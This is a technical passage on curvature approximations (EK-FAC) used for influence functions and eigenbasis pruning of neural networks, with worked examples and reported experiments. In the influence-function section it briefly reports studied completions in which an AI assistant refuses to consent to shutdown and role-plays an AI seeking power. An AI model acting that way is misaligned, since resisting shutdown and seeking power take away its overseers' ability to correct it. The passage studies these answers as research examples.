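Suppose a = (2, s) and g = (2, s), where s is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both A and S are then [[4, 0], [0, 1]]. K-FAC's estimates are [[16, 4], [4, 1]], which equal the measured values, so the correction changes nothing. The weights W_12 and W_21 both have a gradient of 2s on every example, so in the quadratic approximation, raising both by 1 increases the loss by 8, and raising one by 1 while lowering the other by 1 leaves it unchanged. EK-FAC predicts an increase of 4 in both cases. The true eigenvectors for these two weights are rank-two matrices, the sum and the difference of u_1 v_2^T and u_2 v_1^T.

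EK-FAC also treats each layer separately, as K-FAC does. *Better Hessians Matter* explains that the omitted cross-layer entries measure how similarly two layers can change the model's outputs.

George and colleagues point out that a smaller error in F does not guarantee a smaller error in its inverse, which influence functions use. Small eigenvalues contribute little to the Frobenius norm but dominate the inverse.

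### The influence of a training example

Suppose the weights θ minimize the average loss J over N training examples. Now add a term ε L(z, θ) for an extra example z. At the new minimum, the total gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.

As ε changes, θ has to change too. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so

dθ/dε = −H^(−1) ∇L(z, θ).

Let f be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule, its rate of change with respect to ε is −∇f^T H^(−1) ∇L(z, θ), which is the influence of z on f. Adding one copy of z to the training set corresponds to ε = 1/N.

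For a large model, H is impossible to invert, but EK-FAC's approximation is diagonal in the eigenbasis, so inverting it only takes division. Let Q be the gradient of f with respect to one layer's weights, and let R be the gradient of the training text's log-probability, which removes the minus sign. Rotate both, so that Q̃ = U_S^T Q U_A and R̃ = U_S^T R U_A. The layer's contribution is

Σ_ij Q̃_ij R̃_ij / (Λ_ij + γ),

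where γ is the damping. The influence of the text is the sum of this quantity over all layers. A coordinate adds to the influence if the training text and the answer pull it in the same direction, and subtracts from it if they pull in opposite directions.

With damping of 0.1, a coordinate with an eigenvalue of 10 has a weight of 1/10.1, or about 0.099, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.1 has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The same product of gradients counts about fifty times more along the second, flatter direction. Moving the network's parameters along a flat direction raises the loss on the rest of the training data only a little, so one example can shift them a long way. Damping of 0.1 also limits every weight to at most 10. Without damping, an eigenvalue of 0.0001 would have a weight of 10,000, and a small error in estimating that eigenvalue could dominate the sum.

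The eigenvalue is the mean squared gradient, so gradients along flat directions are usually small. Flat directions therefore don't supply fifty times more of the influence, despite their larger weight. If both gradients have the typical size √Λ, the size of the contribution is Λ/(Λ + γ). With γ = 0.1, that is 0.99 for an eigenvalue of 10, 0.5 for 0.1 and about 0.01 for 0.001. Coordinates with curvature well above the damping contribute about equally, and those far below it hardly contribute unless there are very many of them.

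The missing off-diagonal entries also affect influence estimates. In the example with s, every training gradient is the same along W_12 and W_21, up to sign. EK-FAC treats these two directions as independent, so together they contribute 8/4.1 = 1.95 to the influence of one example on another with the same s. With the true eigenvectors, they would count only once and contribute 8/8.1 = 0.99.

### Networks that have not converged

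The derivation assumed that training had reached a unique minimum. In large networks, many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have zero or negative eigenvalues. Influence functions have been inaccurate in several comparisons with retraining.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore pose a more local problem. They start from the final weights, wherever training stopped, and slightly reduce the loss on the new example, while penalizing changes to the model's outputs on the training data and, with strength γ, changes to the weights. The solution is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Its derivative has the same form as before, but with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which is always invertible, in place of H.

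Damping therefore helps define what the influence function measures, as well as keeping the computation numerically stable. Changing γ changes the limit on how far the weights may move, and can change which texts come out as influential. Because this measure of influence is local, it gives little information about the effect of retraining the model from scratch. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss changes that require several layers to develop together, such as the formation of a new circuit.

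### Language models with up to 52 billion parameters

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" applies influence functions with corrected eigenvalues to four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The calculation includes only the weights of the MLP layers, the linear layers that process each token separately, and treats attention and embeddings as fixed. The damping for each layer is a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue.

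Grosse and colleagues computed A and S, and from them the eigenvectors, as if the tokens of a text were independent. They then corrected only the eigenvalues, measuring them with the gradient of the whole text, which includes the cross terms between tokens. These terms can be large. If 512 tokens have identical gradients, the mean square of their sum is 512 times what it would be for unrelated gradients of the same size. Grosse and colleagues expect directions related to a text's topic to be correlated over long distances, and directions related to grammar much less so. Measuring each coordinate separately can account for this difference, which a single scaling factor for the layer could not.

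For a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues contain 5.25 times as many numbers as the weights, so they take up a lot of memory. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues split A and S into two blocks each and ignored correlations between the blocks. On the smallest model, this kind of splitting only slightly reduced agreement with full EK-FAC. But it changes what the axes mean, because each eigenvector now involves only half of the layer's inputs or outputs, and in the residual stream the division into halves is arbitrary.

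To investigate an answer, one computes the gradient of its log-probability, rotates it into the eigenbasis, divides by the damped eigenvalues and rotates it back. This happens once per answer. The slow part is computing the gradient of every candidate training text and taking its dot product with the result. Computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining. To reduce the work, Grosse and colleagues sometimes kept only the 10,000 texts whose words overlapped most with the query. More often they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered texts and shared each text's gradient among many queries. To fit the queries in memory, they compressed each query's gradient to a matrix of rank 32, with negligible error in the scores.

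"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with the dot product of the two gradients, which ignores curvature. LiSSA, the standard method until then, approximates the inverse of the curvature matrix by iteration and often needs thousands of steps, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient. On small regression and image-classification tasks, the paper compared each method's estimates for 500 training examples with the changes given by the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which it solved for by optimization. EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than the dot product did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and, over several queries, orders of magnitude faster.

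The 810-million-parameter model gave the same ordering. The texts that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those ranked highest by the dot product had no noticeable relationship to it. This is good evidence that curvature matters and that EK-FAC approximates it well enough to be useful. But the PBRF is a stand-in for retraining, and Grosse and colleagues did not test how well it predicts the effects of retraining.

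### Where influence sits

Because EK-FAC ignores curvature between layers, the influence of a text is the sum of one contribution per layer. Grosse and colleagues used this to measure how much each layer contributes. Influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest, over the 500 most influential texts for each of 50 queries.

Among individual queries, influence was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and mostly in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. For role-playing answers, such as those in which the model played an AI seeking power, influence was also mainly in the middle layers, with some in the lowest and highest layers. The smallest model had a similar but less consistent pattern.

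They also ranked texts using only a third of the layers at a time. In one query, the prompt was a sentence about how economists measure inflation, and the completion was "the Consumer Price Index". The top text contained that phrase when they used only the upper or only the lower layers. When they used only the middle layers, the top text discussed the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence but didn't mention the index. This suggests that the middle layers hold more general associations, though the comparison covered only texts that already ranked among the top 10,000 overall.

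The even spread of average influence across layers is harder to interpret. Doubling all of a layer's gradients would quadruple its eigenvalues, its damping and the products Q̃_ij R̃_ij, leaving its contribution unchanged. The method therefore removes differences in gradient size between layers before comparing them. Differences between queries are more informative because this normalization is the same for every query. The sum still omits any influence that depends on two layers changing together.

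### Influential documents and single directions

Grosse and colleagues interpret documents. They read the highest-ranked texts, asked crowdworkers to summarize some of them, and drew conclusions about how the model generalizes. For example, they examined an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. The top texts for the smallest model merely shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". The top text for the largest model was a passage from a novel in which a computer called Hal pleads with a human crew to stay. They also found that a text about a fictional president had much less influence if the name came before the description instead of after it.

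Influence scores can be accurate even if no eigenvector has a meaning, because each score is a sum over all coordinates, and different axes could give the same sum. If two coordinates have equal eigenvalues, rotating their axes within the plane they span changes no influence score. With damping, the same is nearly true of all coordinates with eigenvalues far below γ, because their weights are all close to 1/γ. Accurate influence scores are therefore evidence that EK-FAC approximates curvature well, but only weak evidence that its individual directions are units of the network's computation.

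### Does better curvature give better scores?

*Better Hessians Matter* tests this on fully connected networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For comparison, it retrains the networks on 100 random subsets of half the data, with 50 random seeds for each subset, or about 5,000 training runs per setting. A method scores well if it correctly ranks the subsets by their effect on the model's predictions.

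Better approximations generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix with a separate block for each layer, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Each step adds one approximation, so its effect can be measured separately. EK-FAC replaces the true eigenvectors of the layer blocks with K-FAC's, and K-FAC also replaces the measured eigenvalues with products of the Kronecker factors' eigenvalues. The table gives rounded results for networks with eight layers of 16 units, after 10, 100 and 1,000 passes through the data.

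| Approximation added | Share of curvature error (10 / 100 / 1,000 passes) | Share of lost score (10 / 100 / 1,000 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of Hessian | 4% / 3% / 0% | 72% / 19% / 5% |
| Layers treated separately | 7% / 13% / 8% | 13% / 26% / 47% |
| K-FAC's eigenvectors | 30% / 27% / 51% | −2% / 30% / 9% |
| K-FAC's eigenvalues | 60% / 58% / 41% | 18% / 24% / 39% |

The paper's abstract attributes most of the error to the eigenvalues, which is correct after 10 and 100 passes but not after 1,000, when the eigenvectors account for more. K-FAC's eigenvectors also matched the true ones less well in deeper networks.

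Curvature error and lost accuracy are not closely related. After 1,000 passes, the wrong eigenvectors cause half of the curvature error but only 9% of the loss in score, while ignoring the links between layers causes 8% of the error and 47% of the loss. If this held in larger models, EK-FAC would already correct an error that causes much of the loss in score, and better eigenvectors within each layer would help less than modelling interactions between layers.

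I would not put much weight on the exact shares. By 1,000 passes the methods performed almost equally well, so the percentages divide up a small difference. The −2% after 10 passes is more likely noise than a sign that the wrong eigenvectors slightly improved the scores. The experiments discarded all eigenvalues below 0.0001 instead of using damping. With the damping that Grosse and colleagues used, errors in very small eigenvalues should matter less. The networks also had no attention, so the results may not carry over to transformers.

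*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) addresses the remaining error with ASTRA, a method that uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solution with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. ASTRA improved attribution over EK-FAC alone on several architectures and needed fewer iterations than earlier iterative methods. Because it works with the full matrix, it can recover interactions between coordinates and between layers that EK-FAC omits.

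*Under the Influence* (2026) compares three treatments of curvature. The simplest makes no correction and takes the cosine similarity of the two gradients, and the paper cites reasons to think this is a better choice than it sounds. Cosine similarity ignores the length of each gradient, so texts with unusually large gradients cannot dominate the ranking, as they can with the dot product, which did poorly in the tests on language models.

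### Finding groups of training examples

Influence functions score one text at a time for one chosen output. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) uses the eigenbasis to look for directions that many training examples share, without choosing an output first.

The model was a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions and responses. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These matrices had 2.2 million weights in 136 modules. For each example, Rosser computes the gradient with respect to these weights, rotates it into the EK-FAC eigenbasis and keeps 50 leading coordinates per module, or 6,800 in total. Rosser then divides each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue plus a small constant.

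With this scaling, the dot product of two examples' vectors is the influence formula above, restricted to the coordinates kept. Examples that lie close together would therefore strongly influence each other. Rosser scales the vectors to equal length and applies sparse dictionary learning, which here finds 500 directions, or "atoms", such that a few of them approximately reconstruct each vector.

The most coherent atoms grouped examples by type of task rather than by subjects such as science or history. The top five covered short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. An atom's coherence is the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its top 20 examples. Most atoms had low coherence, with only 43 of the 500 above 0.1. The result also depended on the penalty for using many atoms. With a penalty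 ten times weaker, each atom covered about 2,500 examples, half the dataset. With one ten times stronger, no atoms were active.

Rosser then converted five atoms back into changes to the weights and tested each on 100 questions to see whether it altered the model's behaviour. Moving the weights along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way reduced it to zero. Another atom cut requests for missing input from 50% to zero. Increases were smaller for the other atoms, with code blocks rising from 42% to 58% and yes-or-no answers from 39% to 51%.

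These are the best results from ten settings per atom (five strengths in each direction), and answers were counted by matching simple text patterns. The rise in bulleted lists is the strongest evidence that an atom controls a behaviour. Suppression is weaker evidence because damaging a model can also stop it from producing a particular format, and the yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent at high strengths. An atom's coherence did not predict its control over behaviour, since the bulleted-list atom had a coherence of only 0.103.

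Dictionary learning builds each atom as a new direction that can mix eigenbasis coordinates from all 136 modules, and the eigenbasis supplies the scaling and compression. If individual coordinates already matched the tasks, dictionary learning would have been unnecessary. However, the result is not a fair test of the coordinates, because Rosser looked for patterns across the whole network and each coordinate belongs to a single layer.

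It is also unclear how much the rotation contributes. Rosser argues that without it, directions of high curvature would dominate and hide differences in meaning. *ELROND* (2026) extracts directions from raw gradients using PCA and a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a few active features. Its results can't settle the question because it studies a different kind of model, diffusion models (a type of image generator), and looks for visual attributes. A direct test would run the same dictionary learning on Rosser's gradients with and without the rotation.

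## Pruning a layer in the eigenbasis

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. Influence scores sum over all of a layer's coordinates, but pruning deletes particular directions, so one can measure how much the loss rises. Wang and colleagues designed EigenDamage to prune in the eigenbasis, adapting an older rule for deleting single weights.

### Saliency rules for single weights

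Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a weight as the rise in loss that deleting it would cause. Deleting every weight in turn and measuring the loss again would take far too long, so they predicted the rise from second derivatives. If the network is at a minimum and the loss is roughly quadratic, deleting the weight w_q costs

½ h_qq w_q²,

where h_qq is the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. One deletes the weights with the lowest saliency, retrains the network and repeats. A small weight can still have a high saliency if the loss curves steeply along it. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first.

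The rule assumes that deleting several weights together raises the loss by the sum of what each deletion would add alone. Le Cun and colleagues tested this on a network for reading handwritten digits, with 2,578 adjustable weights. The sum of the saliencies matched the actual increase in loss for about the first 800 deletions, or roughly 30% of the weights. Beyond that, the loss rose faster than predicted. They attribute this partly to the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which matter more as more weights are deleted, and partly to higher-order terms that the quadratic approximation omits.

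Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, report that the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they tried. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, changes the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. It looks for the change δ that minimizes ½ δ^T H δ while setting w_q to zero. The solution is

δ = −(w_q / [H^(−1)]_qq) H^(−1) e_q,

where e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere, and the predicted cost is w_q² / (2 [H^(−1)]_qq).

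With the earlier Hessian [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and both weights equal to 1, Optimal Brain Damage predicts that deleting the first weight will increase the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon also raises the second weight to 1.9, which reduces the predicted increase to 0.095. The two weights have almost the same effect, so one larger weight can replace both.

Ignoring correlations can also lead to removing the wrong weight. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In one trained network, Optimal Brain Damage removed a weight that the network needed to solve the problem, and retraining could not make up for the loss. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a different weight, and the network still made no errors.

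Optimal Brain Surgeon has its own problem if one deletes many weights in a single round, as is usual in large networks. Wang and colleagues show this with three weights, all equal to 1, and the Hessian

[[1, 0.99, 0.01], [0.99, 1, 0.01], [0.01, 0.01, 0.5]].

Accounting for correlations one weight at a time can be worse than ignoring them. Optimal Brain Surgeon predicts that deleting either of the first two weights would increase the loss by about 0.01, and that deleting the third would increase it by 0.25. To remove two weights, it deletes the first two, with a predicted increase of 0.02. The actual increase is 1.99, because each weight's deletion could be compensated for only while the other remained. Optimal Brain Damage, which ignores correlations, predicts increases of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. It deletes the third weight and one of the others, which increases the loss by 0.76, close to the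 predicted 0.75.

The two rules agree when the Hessian is diagonal, because then [H^(−1)]_qq = 1/h_qq. Wang and colleagues therefore rotate each layer into the eigenbasis, where the correlations are small, and apply the simpler rule there.

### EigenDamage step by step

The procedure for a trained network is as follows.

1. Run the network on training data and compute A and S for each layer.
2. Find their eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and rotate the weights to get C = U_S^T W U_A.
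3. Square each coefficient C_ij and multiply it by the curvature mass λ_i μ_j. Half of the result is the coordinate's saliency. Wang and colleagues leave out the half, which does not affect the ranking.
4. Add up the saliencies in each row and each column. A row sum is the predicted cost of deleting one output direction, and a column sum is the predicted cost of deleting one input direction.
5. Pool the sums from all layers and set one threshold. With a pruning ratio of 90%, for example, 90% of the sums lie at or below it.
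6. Delete the rows and columns at or below the threshold, together with their eigenvectors.
7. Fine-tune the smaller network, that is, train it further on the original data.

Wang and colleagues write W as inputs by outputs, so the rows in their paper are input directions and the columns are output directions.

The same threshold can be used for every layer because all the sums predict increases in the same loss. Pruning then removes more directions from a layer with many unimportant ones than from a layer with few. The curvature is estimated from K-FAC's products of eigenvalues, without the EK-FAC correction, so it can be wrong where particular inputs matter only to particular outputs.

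The earlier layer with four weights had the saliencies [[48, 4], [3, 1]]. The total saliency removed is 3 + 1 = 4 for the second output direction and 4 + 1 = 5 for the second input direction. Removing both directions gives a total of 8, not 9, because both sums include the saliency of u_2 v_2^T.

Suppose we prune only the second input direction. In the original coordinates, this changes the weights from [[3, 1], [0, 2]] to [[2, 2], [1, 1]]. The matrix loses its only zero, and its rank falls from two to one because the second row is now half the first. Pruning in the eigenbasis generally reduces a matrix's rank without making it sparse, because it removes directions that mix many inputs or outputs.

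The pruned layer keeps what is left of U_A^T, C and U_S as three separate stages, because multiplying them together would lose the benefit of the low rank. Pruning narrows only the middle of the layer and leaves the number of inputs and outputs unchanged, so the layer still fits the ones around it. This makes EigenDamage easy to use in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer.

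The two sets of eigenvectors must also be stored. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, keeping half of the directions on each side would require about 21 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. The layer shrinks only if fewer than about 41% of the directions on each side remain. Hassibi and Stork had already noted that removing a degree of freedom in an arbitrary direction, instead of setting a single weight to zero, usually produces a network that takes longer to describe.

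Input eigenvectors are especially large in convolution layers, where each covers a whole patch of the image. Wang and colleagues shrink them by ignoring correlations between positions within a patch. For 3 by 3 pixel filters, this reduces the matrix of input eigenvectors to 1/81 of its original size. Each input direction is then a mixture of channels that is the same at every position, instead of a spatial pattern.

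The quadratic approximation becomes unreliable when a large part of the network is removed at once, so one can also prune in several rounds. After fine-tuning, one computes new factors for the small middle matrix, finds their eigenvectors U_A' and U_S', and prunes again. The new rotations merge with the old ones through U_A ← U_A U_A' and U_S ← U_S U_S', so the layer keeps three stages however many rounds there are. With six rounds, EigenDamage did slightly better than competing methods on VGG networks and much better on ResNets. The final axes are computed from a network that has been through several rounds of training, so they may differ from the eigenvectors of the original model.

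### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues tested EigenDamage on image classifiers. After one round of pruning, they fine-tuned each network for 150 epochs, or passes through the training data. They repeated each experiment five times.

Four of the five competing methods apply Optimal Brain Damage or Optimal Brain Surgeon to whole filters in the original coordinates. C-OBD and C-OBS add up the saliencies of the weights in each filter, while Kron-OBD and Kron-OBS use K-FAC to account for correlations within a filter. The fifth, NN Slimming, was a leading filter-pruning method that adds a penalty during training. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small images in 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. The table gives the accuracy of EigenDamage and of the most accurate competing method on the same network. The figures in brackets are the shares of the original weights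 and arithmetic operations that remain.

| Network and data | Pruning ratio | Unpruned | EigenDamage | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 73.34% | 65.18% (2.7%, 11%) | 60.70% (2.4%, 17%) |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 78.17% | 65.72% (4.8%, 5%) | 63.62% (6.4%, 4%) |
| Pre-activation ResNet29, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 75.70% | 65.11% (7.7%, 9%) | 49.48% (6.3%, 4%) |
| VGG19, Tiny-ImageNet | 50% | 61.56% | 58.20% (38%, 34%) | 53.82% (33%, 24%) |
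| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 94.17% | 92.29% (2.9%, 13%) | 92.92% (2.5%, 19%) |

Networks pruned at the same ratio differ in size, because the ratio counts filters or directions, which are not all the same size. The largest gap, almost 16 percentage points on the pre-activation ResNet, is not a fair measure of the method, because EigenDamage's network kept more weights than the best rival's and used about 2.6 times as many operations. The first two rows are better evidence. On VGG19 with CIFAR-100, EigenDamage scored 4.5 points higher than the best rival with about as many weights and fewer operations, and on ResNet32 it scored two points higher with a quarter fewer weights.

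Pruning in the eigenbasis did not outperform the other methods on CIFAR-10 with VGG19. Wang and colleagues attribute the similar results to the simplicity of the task and the network, which leaves little room for one method to do better than another.

### Loss before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can restore much of what pruning removed, so accuracy after fine-tuning is a poor test of the coordinates. In Le Cun and colleagues' digit network, the saliencies stopped predicting the loss once about 30% of the weights were gone, yet after retraining the network performed almost as well with 60% gone as it had before pruning.

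Wang and colleagues also plotted the training loss immediately after pruning. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, EigenDamage removed 80% of the weights with a negligible increase in loss. The methods that pruned in the original coordinates all raised the loss much higher, to about the level of a network that gives every class the same probability.

Before fine-tuning, the network pruned with EigenDamage still worked and those pruned with the four closest competing methods did not, but this difference disappeared after fine-tuning. At a pruning ratio of 60%, which removed 77% to 82% of the weights, EigenDamage reached 93.98% accuracy after fine-tuning, and the other four methods reached 94.00% to 94.09%.

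The loss curves are good evidence that directions with low saliency in the eigenbasis are dispensable, even when a great many are removed together. They also show more directly than the earlier plot of one layer's Fisher matrix that the directions affect the loss nearly independently.

The experiments do not separate the contribution of the gradient covariance from that of the activation covariance. Wang and colleagues compared EigenDamage with methods that prune filters and with CP-decomposition, a low-rank method that approximates the weights without regard to the loss. EigenDamage did much better than CP-decomposition, but none of the other methods removed principal components of the activations alone. If activations hardly vary along many directions, PCA would also find directions that are safe to delete.

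### Dispensable on average

Saliency is an average over data, so a direction that matters a lot on a few inputs can have the same saliency as one that matters slightly on all of them. A pruning method treats the two alike, although the first might be essential to a rare skill. Low saliency shows only that the network can work without a direction on the kind of data used to measure saliency.

A high saliency does not prove that a direction is meaningful either. Suppose a pruned layer keeps 100 input directions. Rotating these directions among themselves and adjusting the coefficients to compensate would give exactly the same pruned layer. The layer depends on the space that the directions span, and the eigenvectors are only one set of axes for that space. Successful pruning is therefore evidence that the eigenbasis separates the important part of a layer's inputs and outputs from the unimportant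 part, but it does not single out any axis within the important part.

Earlier researchers hoped that pruning would make networks readable. Hassibi and Stork reduced a network for a small logical puzzle from 58 weights to 14 without loss of accuracy, and argued that one could recover the underlying rules from the remaining weights. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) mentions similar reports about networks with tens or hundreds of weights, but leaves open whether pruning makes models with millions or billions much easier to interpret. The puzzle network also had the advantage that its inputs had known meanings and each remaining weight connected two identifiable units, whereas a single direction in the eigenbasis can involve thousands of neurons.

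### Curvature without eigenvector deletion in language models

Later methods for compressing language models kept K-FAC's curvature but mostly stopped deleting eigenvectors. *The LLM Surgeon* (van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) uses the two factors to choose which rows and columns of W to delete in the original coordinates. Like Optimal Brain Surgeon, it accounts for correlations by adjusting the remaining weights, but it computes one joint adjustment for all the deleted rows or columns. It still chooses what to delete as if each deletion's effect on the loss were independent of the others. Because the quadratic approximation is reliable only for small changes, it prunes in up to 40 rounds and measures the curvature again each time.

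In the layer with four weights, removing the second input raises the loss by 8. Adjusting the first column of weights to compensate reduces this increase to 6. Removing the second input direction in the eigenbasis instead raises the loss by 5. The adjustment therefore recovers most of the benefit of the rotation without adding matrices to the layer.

The LLM Surgeon experiments show how much correlations matter in a large model. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues removed half of the weights from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, in whole rows and columns, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity rose from 5.1 to 46.6 with no adjustment to the remaining weights, to 25.6 with adjustments that accounted for correlations within single rows and columns, and to 15.4 with a joint adjustment.

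They also compared removal scores based on activations alone with scores that also used gradients, without adjusting the remaining weights in either case. After just 10% of the weights were removed, Llama 2 had a perplexity above 14,000 with activations alone and 5.5 with gradients as well. The gap was much smaller on a model with 125 million parameters, where the perplexities were 33.3 and 28.0. This suggests that the gradient covariance carries information that PCA would miss. But these methods rank rows and columns of W, so the result does not show that the eigenvectors of S are good axes.

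A second approach keeps EigenDamage's narrow layers but chooses different directions. According to K-FAC, replacing W with another matrix L costs half the squared Frobenius norm of

S^(1/2) (W − L) A^(1/2).

The matrix square roots stretch each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, so errors along directions with high curvature count for more. To find the best L of a given rank, one computes S^(1/2) W A^(1/2), takes its SVD, keeps the largest terms and undoes the stretching. *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity* (Chekalina, Moskovskiy et al., 2025) compresses language models this way.

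For the layer with four weights, the squared singular values of the stretched matrix are 108 and 4. Keeping only the first gives a matrix of rank one at a cost of 2, half the cost of removing the second output direction in the eigenbasis. The result is approximately

[[2.88, 1.15], [1.15, 0.46]].

This layer reads its input and writes its output along (2.5, 1), which is not an eigenvector of A or S. The eigenvectors of K-FAC's curvature estimate would generally not be the best directions to keep, even if the estimate were perfect.

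This solution also does not depend on arbitrary scales. If we multiply the first input by 10 and compensate in W, as before, the estimated increase in loss from deleting the second input eigenvector goes from 5 to about 5.9. For the best rank-one layer, the estimated increase is still 2, and the layer computes the same function as before.

Chekalina and colleagues search for the Kronecker product closest to the measured Fisher matrix, rather than multiplying K-FAC's two averages. They usually compute that matrix with training labels, which makes it the empirical Fisher. Their method removed up to half of a model's weights and, on most tasks, matched or beat methods that use only activations or a diagonal Fisher matrix. In some layers of Llama 2, a single Kronecker product appeared to leave a noticeable part of the curvature unexplained. The best solution for the approximate curvature need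 not be the best for the real loss. *Mind the Approximation* (2026), which applies the same stretching to vision transformers, also stresses that the result depends on how well the two factors capture the relevant curvature.

Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2026), in *Two for the Price of One*, use the eigenbasis only for computation. Their algorithm, CACTUS, looks for a sparse matrix that minimizes the increase in loss predicted by K-FAC. At each step, it rotates the problem into the eigenbasis, solves for each coefficient separately with one division, and rotates the answer back. It then sets small weights to zero in the original coordinates, so that the pattern of zeros can suit the hardware. On a model with 4 billion parameters, CACTUS ran more than 28 times faster than LLM Surgeon. Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993), in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, had already explored using an eigenspace to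 save computation and storage.

Makni and colleagues also tested whether pruned models preserve influence estimates. They used pruned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to select 5% of a training set, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the unpruned model on each selection. The fine-tuned model scored 49.4% on a reasoning benchmark with the CACTUS selection and 47.2% with the selection from ALPS, a similar algorithm that ignores gradients. A selection made with the unpruned model gave 49.5%. The CACTUS and ALPS selections differed less than these scores suggest, since they shared 54% and 52% of their examples, respectively, with the unpruned model's selection.

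## Separating memorized text from general skills by curvature

Merullo and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, delete coordinates with low curvature because they expect these to hold text that the model has memorized word for word, whereas pruning removes whatever a network doesn't need. If Merullo and colleagues are right, deleting these coordinates could stop a model from reciting its training data and leave its general skills mostly intact, without requiring a list of the memorized passages in advance.

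### Sharp alone, flat on average

Merullo and colleagues look for memorized text at the bottom of the curvature spectrum. Earlier research seems to place it at the top, because it linked memorization to high curvature. If a model reproduces one training example exactly, a small change to the relevant weights can break the recitation and steeply raise the loss on that example. Small changes disrupt general skills less.

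A direction that only one memorized example uses can have high curvature for that example but low curvature over the dataset, because the dataset's Fisher matrix is the average of one matrix per example. Suppose one of 1,000 examples is memorized and has a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other example uses, while all 1,000 have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction. Averaged over the dataset, the memorized example's direction has a curvature of 0.1, a tenth of the shared direction's.

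Averaging over examples dilutes the curvature of such idiosyncratic directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel, but strictly they can't, because no example contributes negative curvature to a Fisher matrix. Averaging dilutes anything rare in the same way, so low average curvature can indicate an obscure fact or a seldom-used method of calculation as well as verbatim memorization.

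The model's confidence may also make memorized text look flat, because tokens it predicts with near certainty usually contribute little to S. Memorized passages may then add little to the average, even along directions that many of them share. Two of the studies that found sharp curvature at memorized examples measured it with respect to the network's inputs, not its weights. This leaves less direct evidence about the weights, although Merullo and colleagues consider the difference unimportant.

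### Which input directions respond

OLMo 2 suits this kind of research because its training data is public. Merullo and colleagues took 112-token passages from Dolma, a corpus used in training, and counted a passage as memorized if the model's top prediction was correct for each of the last 48 tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 1,000 such passages for the 7-billion-parameter model.

In their first test, they left the weights unchanged and projected the activations entering an MLP layer onto the eigenvectors of A. They grouped the eigenvectors into bands and compared each band's average response to memorized passages with its response to other, "clean" text. At layer 22, the bottom half of the eigenvectors responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to clean text. The relative response to memorized text decreased with each band from bottom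 to top. The singular vectors of W also separated the two kinds of text in some layers, but without a consistent order.

This test provides little evidence about the gradient half of the eigenbasis because it uses only input eigenvectors. Merullo and colleagues sorted them by K-FAC's products λ_i μ_j, but for any one output eigenvector, these products rank the input eigenvectors in the same order as the activation eigenvalues μ_j. The test is therefore close to a test of uncentred PCA on the activations.

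The memorized passages may also be a different kind of text from the clean text. The random sample that Merullo and colleagues print includes runs of numbers, HTML tutorials and website boilerplate. Such text would probably activate unusual directions even if the model had not memorized it.

### The edit

For the edit itself, Merullo and colleagues use both halves of the eigenbasis. They express a weight matrix through its coefficients C and rank every pair of eigenvectors by its curvature mass, λ_i μ_j. Starting from the top, they keep pairs until these hold a chosen share of the total mass, which is the sum of the λ_i times the sum of the μ_j. They set all other coefficients to zero and rotate back:

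W' = U_S (C ∘ M) U_A^T.

Here M is a matrix with a 1 for each pair they keep and a 0 for each pair they delete, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. They do not retrain the model afterward.

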